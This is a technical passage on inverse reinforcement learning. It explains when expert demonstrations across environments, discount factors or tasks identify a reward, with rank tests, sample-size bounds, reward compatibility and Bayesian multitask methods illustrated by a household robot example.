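With the exit blocked, the expert's odds in state 2 show that the immediate reward for moving is 5 higher than for staying. In the original environment, she chose evenly between the two in the same state, so moving must have given her 5 less in discounted future value than staying. Hence 0.5 × (V(2) − V(1)) = 5, and state 2 is worth 10 more than state 1 in that environment. An observer could not have calculated this difference from the original environment alone. With it, the formula from Cao and colleagues gives the whole reward up to a constant.

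This works for any reward, which we can show by comparing the shaping terms of the two environments. Let w₁ and w₂ be the values of v for the original environment, and u₁ and u₂ the values for the blocked one.

| State and action | Shaping term, original | Shaping term, exit blocked |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 0.5w₁ | 0.5u₁ |
| State 1, move | w₁ − 0.5w₂ | u₁ − 0.5u₂ |
| State 2, stay | 0.5w₂ | 0.5u₂ |
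| State 2, move | w₂ − 0.5w₁ | 0.5u₂ |

If a change is a shaping term in both environments, the entries within each row must be equal. The rows for staying require u₁ = w₁ and u₂ = w₂. The last row then requires w₁ = w₂, so the only such changes are constants.

### A test for any pair of environments

Cao and colleagues state the general condition. Take two environments with the same states and actions, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and expectations E₁ and E₂ over the next state. Suppose two functions w and u satisfy

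w(s) − γ₁ E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂ E₂[u(s′)]

for every state and action. The pair of environments is value-distinguishing if this is possible only when at least one of the functions is constant. Their theorem says that two soft-optimal policies from such a pair either determine the shared reward up to a constant or are consistent with no shared reward at all. The second outcome is useful too. In the house with 400 reward numbers, the observer has 400 equations for 200 unknown values, so the data can reveal that the person wanted different things in the two houses, or that she isn't soft-optimal.

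The definition is hard to check directly, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces it to calculating the rank of a matrix. For each action a, let T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Placing I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side for each action and stacking the results gives a matrix whose rank (its number of linearly independent rows) is at most 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank reaches that maximum.

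For the two-state example, the matrix is:

| State and action | w₁ | w₂ | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| State 1, move | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| State 2, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State 2, move | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The second row is twice the first minus the third, and the fourth is independent of the rest, so the rank is 3, which equals 2 × 2 − 1. With n environments, the matrix has n|S| columns and its rank must reach n|S| − 1.

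Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank reached its maximum of 35 for all 100 random seeds. They also used a grid of 100 squares in which the agent sometimes slips to a random neighbouring square. Observing two experts, with slip probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. These calculations use the experts' exact policies, which no finite set of demonstrations provides.

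Two rewards can be hard to tell apart in practice even when the environment passes the rank test. Suppose the exit from state 2 fails one time in a hundred instead of being blocked. The rank is still 3, but under the second reward the expert chooses "move" with probability 0.509 in state 2 and 0.503 in state 1, while under the first she still chooses evenly. Distinguishing 0.509 from 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 11,000 observed choices in state 2.

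Cao and colleagues recommend checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix responds to changes in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the constants. If the second smallest is close to zero, small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward.

Errors in the transition probabilities can also make the rank misleading. Rolland and colleagues prove that a positive rank test on estimated matrices is reliable if the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε √(2|A|) max(γ₁, γ₂), where |A| is the number of actions and ε bounds the error in each transition matrix. In the two-state example with the exit blocked, this singular value is about 0.30 and the bound is ε, so fairly rough estimates would be enough.

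### Two discount factors

The two environments can also differ only in the discount factor. Suppose a second expert pursues the same reward in the original two-state environment but is more patient (γ = 0.9). Under the first reward, she chooses evenly. Under the second, state 2 is worth 10 more than state 1 for her too, but she discounts this advantage only to 9, which is more than the 5 she gives up by moving there. She therefore moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.98, and stays in state 2 with the same probability.

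Rolland and colleagues give the general necessary and sufficient condition for two discount factors to determine the reward up to a constant. The actions must differ enough in where they lead. More precisely, if we subtract each action's transition matrix from that of one fixed action and stack the differences, the resulting matrix must have rank |S| − 1. Both the grid and the two-state environment satisfy this condition.

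The observer must know both discount factors and be sure that the two experts have the same reward function. An impatient expert who crosses the rug may do so because she cares less about rugs, not because she is impatient. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert in an environment that changes over time, which makes a shared reward more plausible, provided that she adapts to each change.

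### Ambiguity that no environment removes

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can determine the reward up to a single constant if the state includes an exogenous variable, which is one whose changes depend only on its own previous value. Each value of the variable has its own unknown constant. Suppose the state includes whether it is raining. Adding 10 to every reward on rainy days doesn't change what the person does in any house or climate, because she has no influence on the rain.

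This is harmless as long as the robot cannot influence the variable either. But suppose the variable is room temperature, and the thermostat was out of the person's reach in every observed house. A reward that adds 10 for cold rooms fits her behaviour perfectly, but a robot maximising this reward would turn off the heating if it could reach the thermostat.

Safe transfer therefore doesn't require full identification. Rolland and colleagues show that transfer is safe exactly when every change to the reward that is a shaping term in all the observed environments is also a shaping term in the target environment. Otherwise, some reward that fits all the experts leads to a suboptimal policy in the target. For two observed environments, this condition also reduces to a rank test, in which extending the matrix to include the target must raise its rank by exactly |S|.

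Rolland and colleagues tested this on a windy version of the grid, with 400 states for the 100 squares and four wind directions. The wind pushes the agent one square at each step, and the experts faced winds with different probabilities. The ambiguity shrank until the fourth expert was added, and further experts did not reduce it. The recovered reward was still wrong, but it produced the optimal policy for a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the ambiguity stopped shrinking after four experts because there are four wind directions.

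If the observer has seen only two discount factors in one environment, the condition holds for every other discount factor when some action commutes with all the others. An action commutes with another if taking them in either order gives the same probabilities for where the agent ends up. An action that always leaves the agent in place commutes with every other action. Without an action that commutes with all the others, the condition can fail, as in a three-state example that Rolland and colleagues constructed.

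Limiting the reward to known features can remove even the ambiguity from exogenous variables, because any candidate must then also differ from the true reward by a combination of those features. Rolland and colleagues used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed. When they limited the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the test identified the three weights exactly. No unknown constant remained, because no combination of these features gives the same reward everywhere. The features came from the economists who built the model, and the result depends on that list being complete.

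### Many tasks in one environment

Demonstrations of many chores in one house do not remove the shaping ambiguity. Each chore has its own unknown reward, so ten chores leave ten separate sets of state values undetermined. For example, the laundry demonstrations don't limit the shaping term in the cup-carrying reward.

Assuming that the rewards share a few unknown building blocks doesn't identify each task's reward either, since an observer can add a shaping term to each block and still explain every demonstration. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses shared building blocks to reduce the computation for many tasks, but it also assumes a known normalisation that every task's true reward satisfies. Related tasks can make the estimates more precise, but they don't narrow the compatible rewards to one.

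In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study tasks whose rewards share an unknown part. A person's reward in each task is the sum of this shared part, such as her concern for safety, and a task-specific part that the agent knows. The transitions may also change between tasks. They assume that the shared part depends only on the state and that the person always acts optimally.

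If the agent may design the tasks, it can measure the shared part of the reward almost directly. In every state, it lets the person either stay there forever or go to a reference state whose reward is fixed at zero, and it adds a known bonus for staying. If she leaves the rug despite a bonus of 0.5, her own reward for being on it is at most −0.5. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards for that state. For rewards between −1 and 1, seven tasks reduce the error below 0.01 in every state, because each task tests all the states at once.

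Known bonuses let an observer measure reward differences from a flawless expert's choices, which would otherwise give only inequalities, but they do not remove the shaping ambiguity. If the shared part of the reward could depend on actions, an observer could add the same shaping term to it in every task in a fixed environment, and no bonus would reveal the change. Assuming that the shared part depends only on the state rules this out. The method also requires the expert to respond to an artificial bonus exactly as she responds to her own preferences.

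Usually the agent has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues then let it act first, and the person demonstrates only if its policy falls short of hers by more than some tolerance ε. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, of candidate rewards that contains the true one.
2. In each task, act optimally for the candidate at the centre plus the task's known reward.
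3. If the person objects, compare her demonstration with the agent's policy. Hers is better under the true reward but no better under the central one, which excludes every candidate on one side of a plane through the centre.
4. Replace the ellipsoid with the smallest one that contains the remaining half.

With d unknown numbers, each objection reduces the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). This is a reduction of at least about 15 per cent for two feature weights, but only 0.5 per cent for 99 separate state rewards. Rewards very close to the true one are never ruled out, so the volume cannot fall below a positive minimum, and the total number of objections is at most of the order d² log(d/ε).

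This guarantee limits how often the agent surprises the person, but the agent may never learn her reward. If the same task comes up every day, one demonstration is enough for the agent to perform it, and the reward remains as ambiguous as before. The agent may make a mistake on an unfamiliar task, and the correction then provides new information. But the person has to check every policy the agent proposes, and each correction must reveal how often she would visit every state. Amin and colleagues extend the method to recorded trajectories.

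### Rewards that depend only on the state

A single environment can be enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues proved this for adversarial IRL, assuming that transitions are deterministic and that the environment satisfies a condition they call decomposability. The learned reward then equals the true one up to a constant, so it is valid under any other transitions. This theorem supports the state-only variant that solved their altered maze.

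Decomposability requires all states to be linked. Two states are linked if both can come directly after the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition holds in a house where a person can always stay put or walk to a neighbouring spot, because each spot is linked to its neighbours and, through them, to every other spot.

It fails if every step the expert takes is between a room and a corridor. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward in every room and subtracting 2 in every corridor then doesn't change her behaviour, because the discounted loss in the next corridor cancels the gain in each room. If the robot's house has a door between two rooms, the altered reward would encourage the robot to walk back and forth through that door.

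Cao and colleagues found that the original theorem is imprecise about the role of the actions, and that on some readings its conditions are insufficient. In an environment with random transitions and only one action, all states may be linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so her behaviour gives no information about the reward. Their corrected version requires either that transitions are deterministic or that each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Under this condition, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked.

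Without either of these assumptions about transitions, the exact condition is the same rank test as for two discount factors.

If no state-only reward fits the expert's policy exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible. This gives a usable reward value for each state and action, but the reward is no longer guaranteed to transfer.

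### How different the environments should be

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how much two environments' shaping spaces differ. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines or planes to spaces of more dimensions. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in their own space. If two environments differ only in their transitions, the first angle between their shaping spaces is always zero, because both spaces contain the constant reward functions.

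The second angle shows how much an observer gains from seeing experts in both environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a larger angle reduces the error in transfer to a new environment. In the two-state example, the angle is about 19 degrees when the exit is blocked, but only 0.14 degrees when the exit fails one time in a hundred.

Similarity between environments helps when the robot has to use a reward from one directly in another. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that local transfer between two environments is guaranteed when the largest angle between them is small. With the unreliable exit, for example, the first and second rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour, so confusing them does little harm there, but watching the expert there also hardly helps to distinguish them.

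Someone collecting demonstrations for a robot should therefore choose houses that differ greatly from one another. If only one house is available, it should resemble the one where the robot will work. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* constructs sets of environments for its experiments, with the angles between them chosen so that transfer is either equally hard between all pairs or easier between some than others.

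### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

These results assume exact policies. With finite data, errors in the learned reward carry over into the policy for the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to limit this. It uses expert demonstrations from a source environment and records of states and actions from a target environment, where the recorded actions need not be good. The two environments may differ in their transitions, discount factor and entropy weight.

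The observer first has to choose one of the compatible rewards. Hao and colleagues do this by fixing the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, which extends the economists' method of setting one action's reward to zero. They do not claim that this identifies the expert's actual reward.

The simplest procedure learns the source reward first and then treats it as known when solving for the target policy. If the fitted source values do not satisfy their Bellman equation, the violation becomes an error in the target reward. A minimax method instead solves the source and target equations together. It searches for value functions that minimise an objective, while a second set of functions maximises the penalty for violating the equations. The target solution includes a correction that cancels the leading effect of the source violation. Both procedures still have errors from estimating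 the transitions, and both would give the same answer with unlimited data.

Hao and colleagues also bound the loss from using the resulting policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from both environments. The bound also grows when the target policy often visits situations that are rare in the data. They do not claim that the joint method is better for every finite dataset, since it solves a larger problem.

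Both methods were tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes of 20 steps each. With the lowest weight on entropy, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss from the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so much better value estimates improved the treatment decisions only slightly. The improvement also appeared at the two higher entropy weights.

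Neither method can correct a wrong choice from the compatible set. In the two-state example, an observer who set the reward for staying to zero would predict that the expert picks each action equally often after the exit is blocked, whereas an expert with the second reward would nearly always choose "move" in state 2. More demonstrations from the original environment would only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. Ordinary records from the target would not reveal the mistake either, because they show where actions lead but not what the expert would choose.

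## What a small number of demonstrations can establish

The person with the cup has shown the robot two trips. Most of the results so far assume that an observer knows her policy exactly, but the robot cannot learn it exactly from two trips.

### Three sources of error

Even unlimited demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, because potential-based shaping doesn't change the expert's choices. An expert who walks to the bedroom may value being there or value each step that brings her closer to it, and we can't tell which by watching more trips through the same house.

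Sampling error comes from observing too few of the expert's choices. Cao and colleagues estimate the policy separately from inferring the reward, by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. Both trips left the kitchen by the corridor, so the estimated probability of taking it is 1. But someone who takes the corridor only 22.4 per cent of the time would choose it twice in a row with probability 0.05. At the 95 per cent confidence level, two trips therefore can't rule out that she prefers the rug. If she is soft-optimal, the corridor's Q could be as much as 1.24 lower than the rug's. Ten corridor trips out of ten would show that the corridor's Q is at least 1.05 higher, and fifty out of fifty would show that it is at least 2.78 higher.

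Missing coverage means the demonstrations never enter some states. Neither trip went through the laundry room, so the robot has no record of what she does there. If she goes through it on one trip in a hundred, an observer needs to watch 299 trips for a 95 per cent chance of seeing her there at least once. If she never goes there, the robot has to ask her to start a trip in that room or use information from other tasks.

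### Matching the expert's features

The robot can do well without knowing her reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, with absolute weights that add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations, written μ, are the expected discounted totals of the features. The policy's expected return is then

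w·μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₖμₖ.

Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same return under any weights, including the expert's unknown ones. If the distance between their feature expectations is at most ε, their returns differ by at most ε, because the difference in return is the dot product of w and the difference in feature expectations, and w has length at most 1. Suppose the person averages 6 discounted steps on bare floor and none on the rug, and the robot averages 5.9 and 0.1. The distance is about 0.14, so the robot's return is at most about 0.14 below the person's, however much she dislikes the rug within that limit on w.

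Abbeel and Ng find such a policy as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if this margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, train a policy that is optimal for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The number of rounds is at most on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). Afterward, a person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the expert's. If the expert always takes one step on the rug, the robot may take two steps on half its trips and none on the rest. Both behaviors get the same average score under any reward that is linear in the features, but the expert may not consider them equivalent.

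The guarantee applies only in the environment where she gave her demonstrations. In a new house, her feature expectations are unknown, so the robot must rely on the weights, which may be wrong. If the features leave out something she cares about, the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest amount of reward they miss.

### How many demonstrations the guarantee needs

The robot has to estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over her demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that its policy loses at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

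m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ),

where the logarithm is natural. Each feature's discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of such bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. After multiplication by 1 − γ, the average of one feature is off by more than τ with probability at most 2 exp(−2τ²m). The probability that any of the k features is off by more than τ is at most k times as large. Setting τ to ε(1 − γ)/(2√k) keeps the distance between the estimated and true feature expectations below ε/2, and the algorithm may use the other ε/2.

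For 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an allowed error of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is 2,000 × log 400, or about 12,000 demonstrations. An error of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible return, which is 10. Halving the allowed error would quadruple the bound.

Much of this number comes from the proof, which allows all ten averages to be off by the maximum amount at once. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, the return can't be off by more than the largest error in any single feature. An algorithm that minimises this largest error needs only 2/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ) demonstrations, or about 1,200.

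Hoeffding's inequality also covers an expert whose totals swing between 0 and 10, such as one who spends one trip entirely on the rug and avoids it on the next. Real demonstrations of a task usually vary much less. If each of the ten feature totals has a standard deviation of 0.5, ten demonstrations reduce the typical distance between estimated and true expectations to 0.5. If the expert always starts in the same place and neither her choices nor their outcomes are random, every trip has the same totals and one demonstration is enough.

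Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 × 128 squares, where 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They used 64 features, one for each block of 16 × 16 squares, and a discount factor of 0.99. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the bound gives about 100,000 demonstrations, but in the experiment a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. Copying the expert's actions in squares she had visited, and acting randomly elsewhere, took far more demonstrations. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose the best policy it produced using the true reward, which a robot in use would not know.

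In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute drive, using 15 features. Each drive had 1,200 recorded moments and many encounters with other cars, so it provided more information than one short trip would. A driver who tried to hit other cars had a collision score of 0.117, and the learned policy scored 0.133. For a driver who avoided collisions, the scores were 0 and 0.0001. Abbeel and Ng chose each policy by inspection and judged by eye how closely it resembled the demonstration, since nobody had specified a true reward.

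The method reproduced the demonstrated driving more faithfully than it recovered the preferences behind it. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the learned weights were 0.81 for the middle lane and −0.51 for the right lane, but only about −0.01 and −0.02 for driving off the road on either side. If the middle lane were closed, a car driven by these weights alone would leave the road rather than move into the right lane.

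### Grading a reward instead of finding the whole compatible set

An observer who wants the entire compatible set may need to see the expert in every state. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with an example that can be illustrated by a building with many rooms. The expert chooses between bare floor and rug once in each room, and "bare floor" is the only feature. If an optimal expert chooses bare floor everywhere, every weight from 0 to 1 is compatible, but if she chooses the rug in even one room, only a weight of 0 is. An observer who has missed a room can't tell which case applies, so the number of observations needed is at least the number of rooms. According to Lazzati and colleagues, Metelli and colleagues had shown in 2023 that the number also grows with the number of states when the environment has no such linear structure.

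Reward compatibility avoids this problem because it grades each reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under that reward. If one room in a 1,000-room building is an exception, a weight of 1 gets a grade of only 0.001, so missing that room hardly matters.

To estimate the grade, Lazzati and colleagues average the returns of the demonstrations under the candidate reward and estimate the best possible return by letting the agent explore the environment on its own. The table shows how many episodes are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, d the number of features and N the number of candidate rewards.

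| Setting | Expert demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A few candidate rewards, finite states | H²/ε² × log(N/δ) | H³SA/ε² × N log(N/δ) |
| Any reward, finite states | H³SA/ε² × log(1/δ) | H³SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Rewards linear in known features, finite states | H³d/ε² × log(1/δ) | H³SA/ε² × (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Rewards and transitions linear in known features | H³d/ε² × log(1/δ) | H⁵d/ε² × (d + log(1/δ)) |

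Neither number in the last row depends on the number of states. The same numbers apply to an imperfect expert if the observer knows what range her shortfall lies in.

A short list of candidates requires the fewest demonstrations. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof gives a worst-case requirement of 2H²/ε² × log(4N/δ) demonstrations, where H is the number of steps, ε the error, N the number of candidates and δ the failure probability. With 10 steps, an error of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, that is 876 demonstrations for one candidate and 1,797 for a hundred, so grading a hundred times as many candidates takes only about twice as many demonstrations.

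Demonstrations from several environments can be combined in the same way. The algorithm in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* searches for the reward that minimises the sum of the experts' shortfalls, while Lazzati and colleagues suggest limiting the largest shortfall.

If the robot cannot explore, some grades remain unknown even with unlimited recordings. Suppose the kitchen has a second door that nobody opens in any recording, and a candidate reward gives 1 for each step in the kitchen or the pantry and 0 in the corridor. Over two steps, a person who goes from the kitchen to the corridor earns 1. If the second door also leads to the corridor, this is the best possible return and the grade is 0. If it leads to the pantry, she could have earned 2, so the grade is 1. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the best and worst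 grades that the recordings allow.

Requiring a perfect worst grade is too strict when the only recordings come from an expert who always takes the same action in each state. Any untried action might lead somewhere better, so a reward function passes only if her action earns the highest immediate reward in every state she visits. This excludes any reward function under which she gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, such as by taking the longer corridor to protect the rug. Accepting slightly imperfect grades allows some of these reward functions to pass.

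Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, study recordings in which the expert chooses the actions but someone else's policy may have determined the states. This lets an observer learn what she would do in states she wouldn't normally reach. Their algorithms use pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning on recorded data that guards against overrating what the data cover poorly. The algorithms need close to the theoretical minimum number of samples, and they guarantee that the learned reward transfers to a new environment if it is similar enough to the original.

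A reward with a good grade may still be unsafe to optimise, since even a reward of zero everywhere gets a perfect grade. Lazzati and colleagues note that requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one does not make the reward safe, because training usually stops at a nearly optimal policy. The reward would be safe if every nearly optimal policy under it visited each state and took each action about as often as the expert does. This condition is feature matching with a separate feature for each state and action.

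### Choosing what the expert demonstrates

A few well-chosen demonstrations can reveal more about the reward function than many repetitions of one. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, crossing a rug has an unknown additional penalty, and the expert acts optimally. If she avoids the rug when the detour takes one extra step, the rug's penalty is at least 1, and repeating this trip a hundred times adds no information. If she also avoids it when the detour takes ten extra steps but crosses it when the detour takes twelve, the penalty is between 10 and 12. A teacher who knows how the robot learns could choose these last two trips on purpose.

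A soft-optimal expert's choices are most informative when they are hard to predict. If she picks one of two exits with probability p, each observation carries information p(1 − p) about the difference in Q. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so observing one even choice gives about as much information as observing 13 nearly certain ones. The robot might therefore ask to see her in a house where the corridor is so long that she is almost as likely to cross the rug.

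*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this idea to choosing among a fixed set of environments. It measures the information from an environment by the curvature of the soft-optimal value as the reward weights change. Where the curvature is zero, the expert's behaviour there reveals nothing about that combination of weights, usually because of shaping or unreachable states. The method has two phases:

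1. Ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn until the estimated weights are reliable enough to calculate the curvature.
2. Then repeatedly choose the environment that offers the most information relative to what earlier demonstrations have provided, and update the weights.

After n rounds, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, however many there are. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. The faster rate is possible because small errors in the weights cause a soft-optimal agent very little loss. If the true difference in Q between two exits is 1 and the robot learns 1.2, it loses 0.0037, counting the entropy bonus. If it learns 1.4, it loses 0.0137, so doubling the error nearly quadruples the loss.

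*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which its method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. This result assumes that the features and the entropy weight are known, and errors in the assumed expert model add to the loss. The method's first phase goes through every environment at least once, which is a drawback when the expert has little time. With ten houses and two demonstrations, the robot would never reach the second phase.

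### Bounding the loss with a prior over rewards

The bound of 12,000 demonstrations holds for every possible set of weights, including ones that no person would have. A Bayesian bound on the loss can be much tighter because unlikely rewards have little effect on it. The observer assigns each candidate reward a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the demonstrations under that reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The observer then calculates how much the robot's policy would lose under each reward, and finds a value that this loss has at most a small probability of exceeding. When there are too many rewards to list, the observer can use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling method, to draw rewards in proportion to their updated probabilities.

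Suppose the corridor's Q minus the rug's Q has one of five values, all equally likely at first, and the robot plans to use the corridor every time. After seeing the person take the corridor twice, the observer has these probabilities:

| Corridor's Q minus rug's Q | Probability of two corridor trips | Updated probability | Robot's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 1 |
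| 0 | 0.250 | 0.152 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.471 | 0 |

The probability of any loss is 5.3 per cent, so the robot loses at most 1 with at least 95 per cent probability. A third corridor trip would lower the probability to 1.7 per cent and the 95 per cent bound to zero.

These numbers depend heavily on the prior. Suppose an observer started out 90 per cent sure that the difference was −2 and spread the rest evenly over the other four values. After two corridor trips, the observer would still give −2 a probability of 24 per cent, and the 95 per cent bound would be 2. If the trips give no information about the laundry room, the bound on what the robot might lose there depends entirely on the prior.

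## Pooling demonstrations from related tasks

Two trips with the cup leave much of the person's reward function undetermined, so the robot's conclusions depend heavily on its prior. Demonstrations of other tasks can supply that prior. An observer who has watched her carry laundry, set the table and feed the dog knows something about how she treats rugs. Whether this helps with the cup depends on what the tasks have in common, and each pooling method makes a different assumption about that.

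### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)). Q* is the ordinary optimal Q-function under the expert's reward, and α measures how reliably she picks good actions. The method uses her recorded actions to update a prior over rewards.

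Suppose a demonstration is three times as likely under goal A as under goal B. If the observer starts with even odds, one demonstration raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.75. If earlier tasks have led the observer to give B a probability of 0.9, one demonstration raises the odds of A from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of only 0.25. Each further demonstration of the same kind triples the odds, so the observer needs three in total to reach 0.75. If earlier tasks have instead led the observer to give A a probability of 0.9, one demonstration raises it to 0.96, a level that takes three demonstrations to reach from even odds.

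If the new task comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, 0.25 is the correct probability for A, since B is the goal in three out of four tasks that produce such a demonstration. An observer who uses the same prior will misjudge this probability if the new task comes from a different mix, for example because a visitor is now carrying the cup. An observer who gave A a prior probability of zero would never infer that A is the goal, however many demonstrations supported it.

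Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors for observers who have no earlier tasks to learn from. A Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, suits problems where most states have negligible rewards. For adventure games, they use a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm, which has no explicit prior, returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the observer knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal.

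A robot with a distribution over rewards has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it loses least on average by acting optimally for the mean reward. A fixed policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average return over the distribution equals its return under the mean reward. If the rug's reward is −10 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, the robot should treat it as −2.5. It should then accept a detour of two steps with a reward of −1 each to avoid the rug, but not a detour of three. This holds for any known transition probabilities, so the robot can also use the mean reward in a new house.

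Calculating the mean takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward has its own optimal policy. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves in small steps from one reward to a neighbouring one and updates the current optimal policy, which usually needs only small changes. They tested it on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using one simulated expert that had not finished learning and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The estimated rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a sampler with simpler computations at each step, which scales better than Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method and handles continuous spaces.

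### Learning the prior itself

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, learn the prior over rewards from the demonstrations. They assume that each task's reward comes from a common population whose make-up the observer doesn't know. The observer starts with a hyperprior, a probability distribution over possible populations, and updates it using the demonstrations of all the tasks together. The tasks may be different chores done by one person, or the same chore done by people with different preferences.

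For example, suppose every task has either goal A or goal B, and the observer initially considers every possible share of A-tasks equally likely. One of ten earlier tasks clearly had goal A, and the other nine had goal B. The expected share of A-tasks is then 2/12, or 17 per cent, rather than the observed 10 per cent. If a demonstration of a new task is three times as likely under goal A as under goal B, it raises the probability that the task has goal A to 38 per cent. After 100 earlier tasks in the same proportions, this probability would be 27 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that follows from treating the 10 per cent share as exact.

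This caution matters most when there are few earlier tasks. After a single earlier task with goal B, an observer who treats the observed share as exact would rule out A permanently. An observer who uses the hyperprior would give A a probability of 0.6 after one demonstration that favours it by three to one.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a candidate population from the hyperprior.
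2. For each task, draw a reward and a reliability α from that population, and compute the probability of the task's demonstration.
3. Multiply these probabilities across tasks to get the weight of the draw.
4. Repeat many times and average each task's rewards using the weights.

A useful draw has to explain the demonstrations from every task at once. If a random reward has a one in ten chance of explaining one demonstration reasonably well, it takes about 10²⁰ draws to explain 20 demonstrations together. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf therefore also use a sampler that improves its draws in small steps. Gleave and Habryka still consider the inference problem intractable even for moderately sized environments.

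A second version of the model replaces the formula for the expert's choices with a prior on how far her policy falls short of the best one. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find this prior more natural to specify, because an observer may have a rough idea of how good the expert is but no reason to believe in a particular formula for her mistakes.

They tested the first version on random environments with 20 tasks and one 50-step demonstration of each. The learned policies lost less than both the demonstrators' own policies and those from a model that assumed a single reward for all tasks. The advantage grew as they added tasks, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. However, they drew the true rewards from the same kind of hierarchical model the method assumes, so the test shows how well the method works when its main assumption is true.

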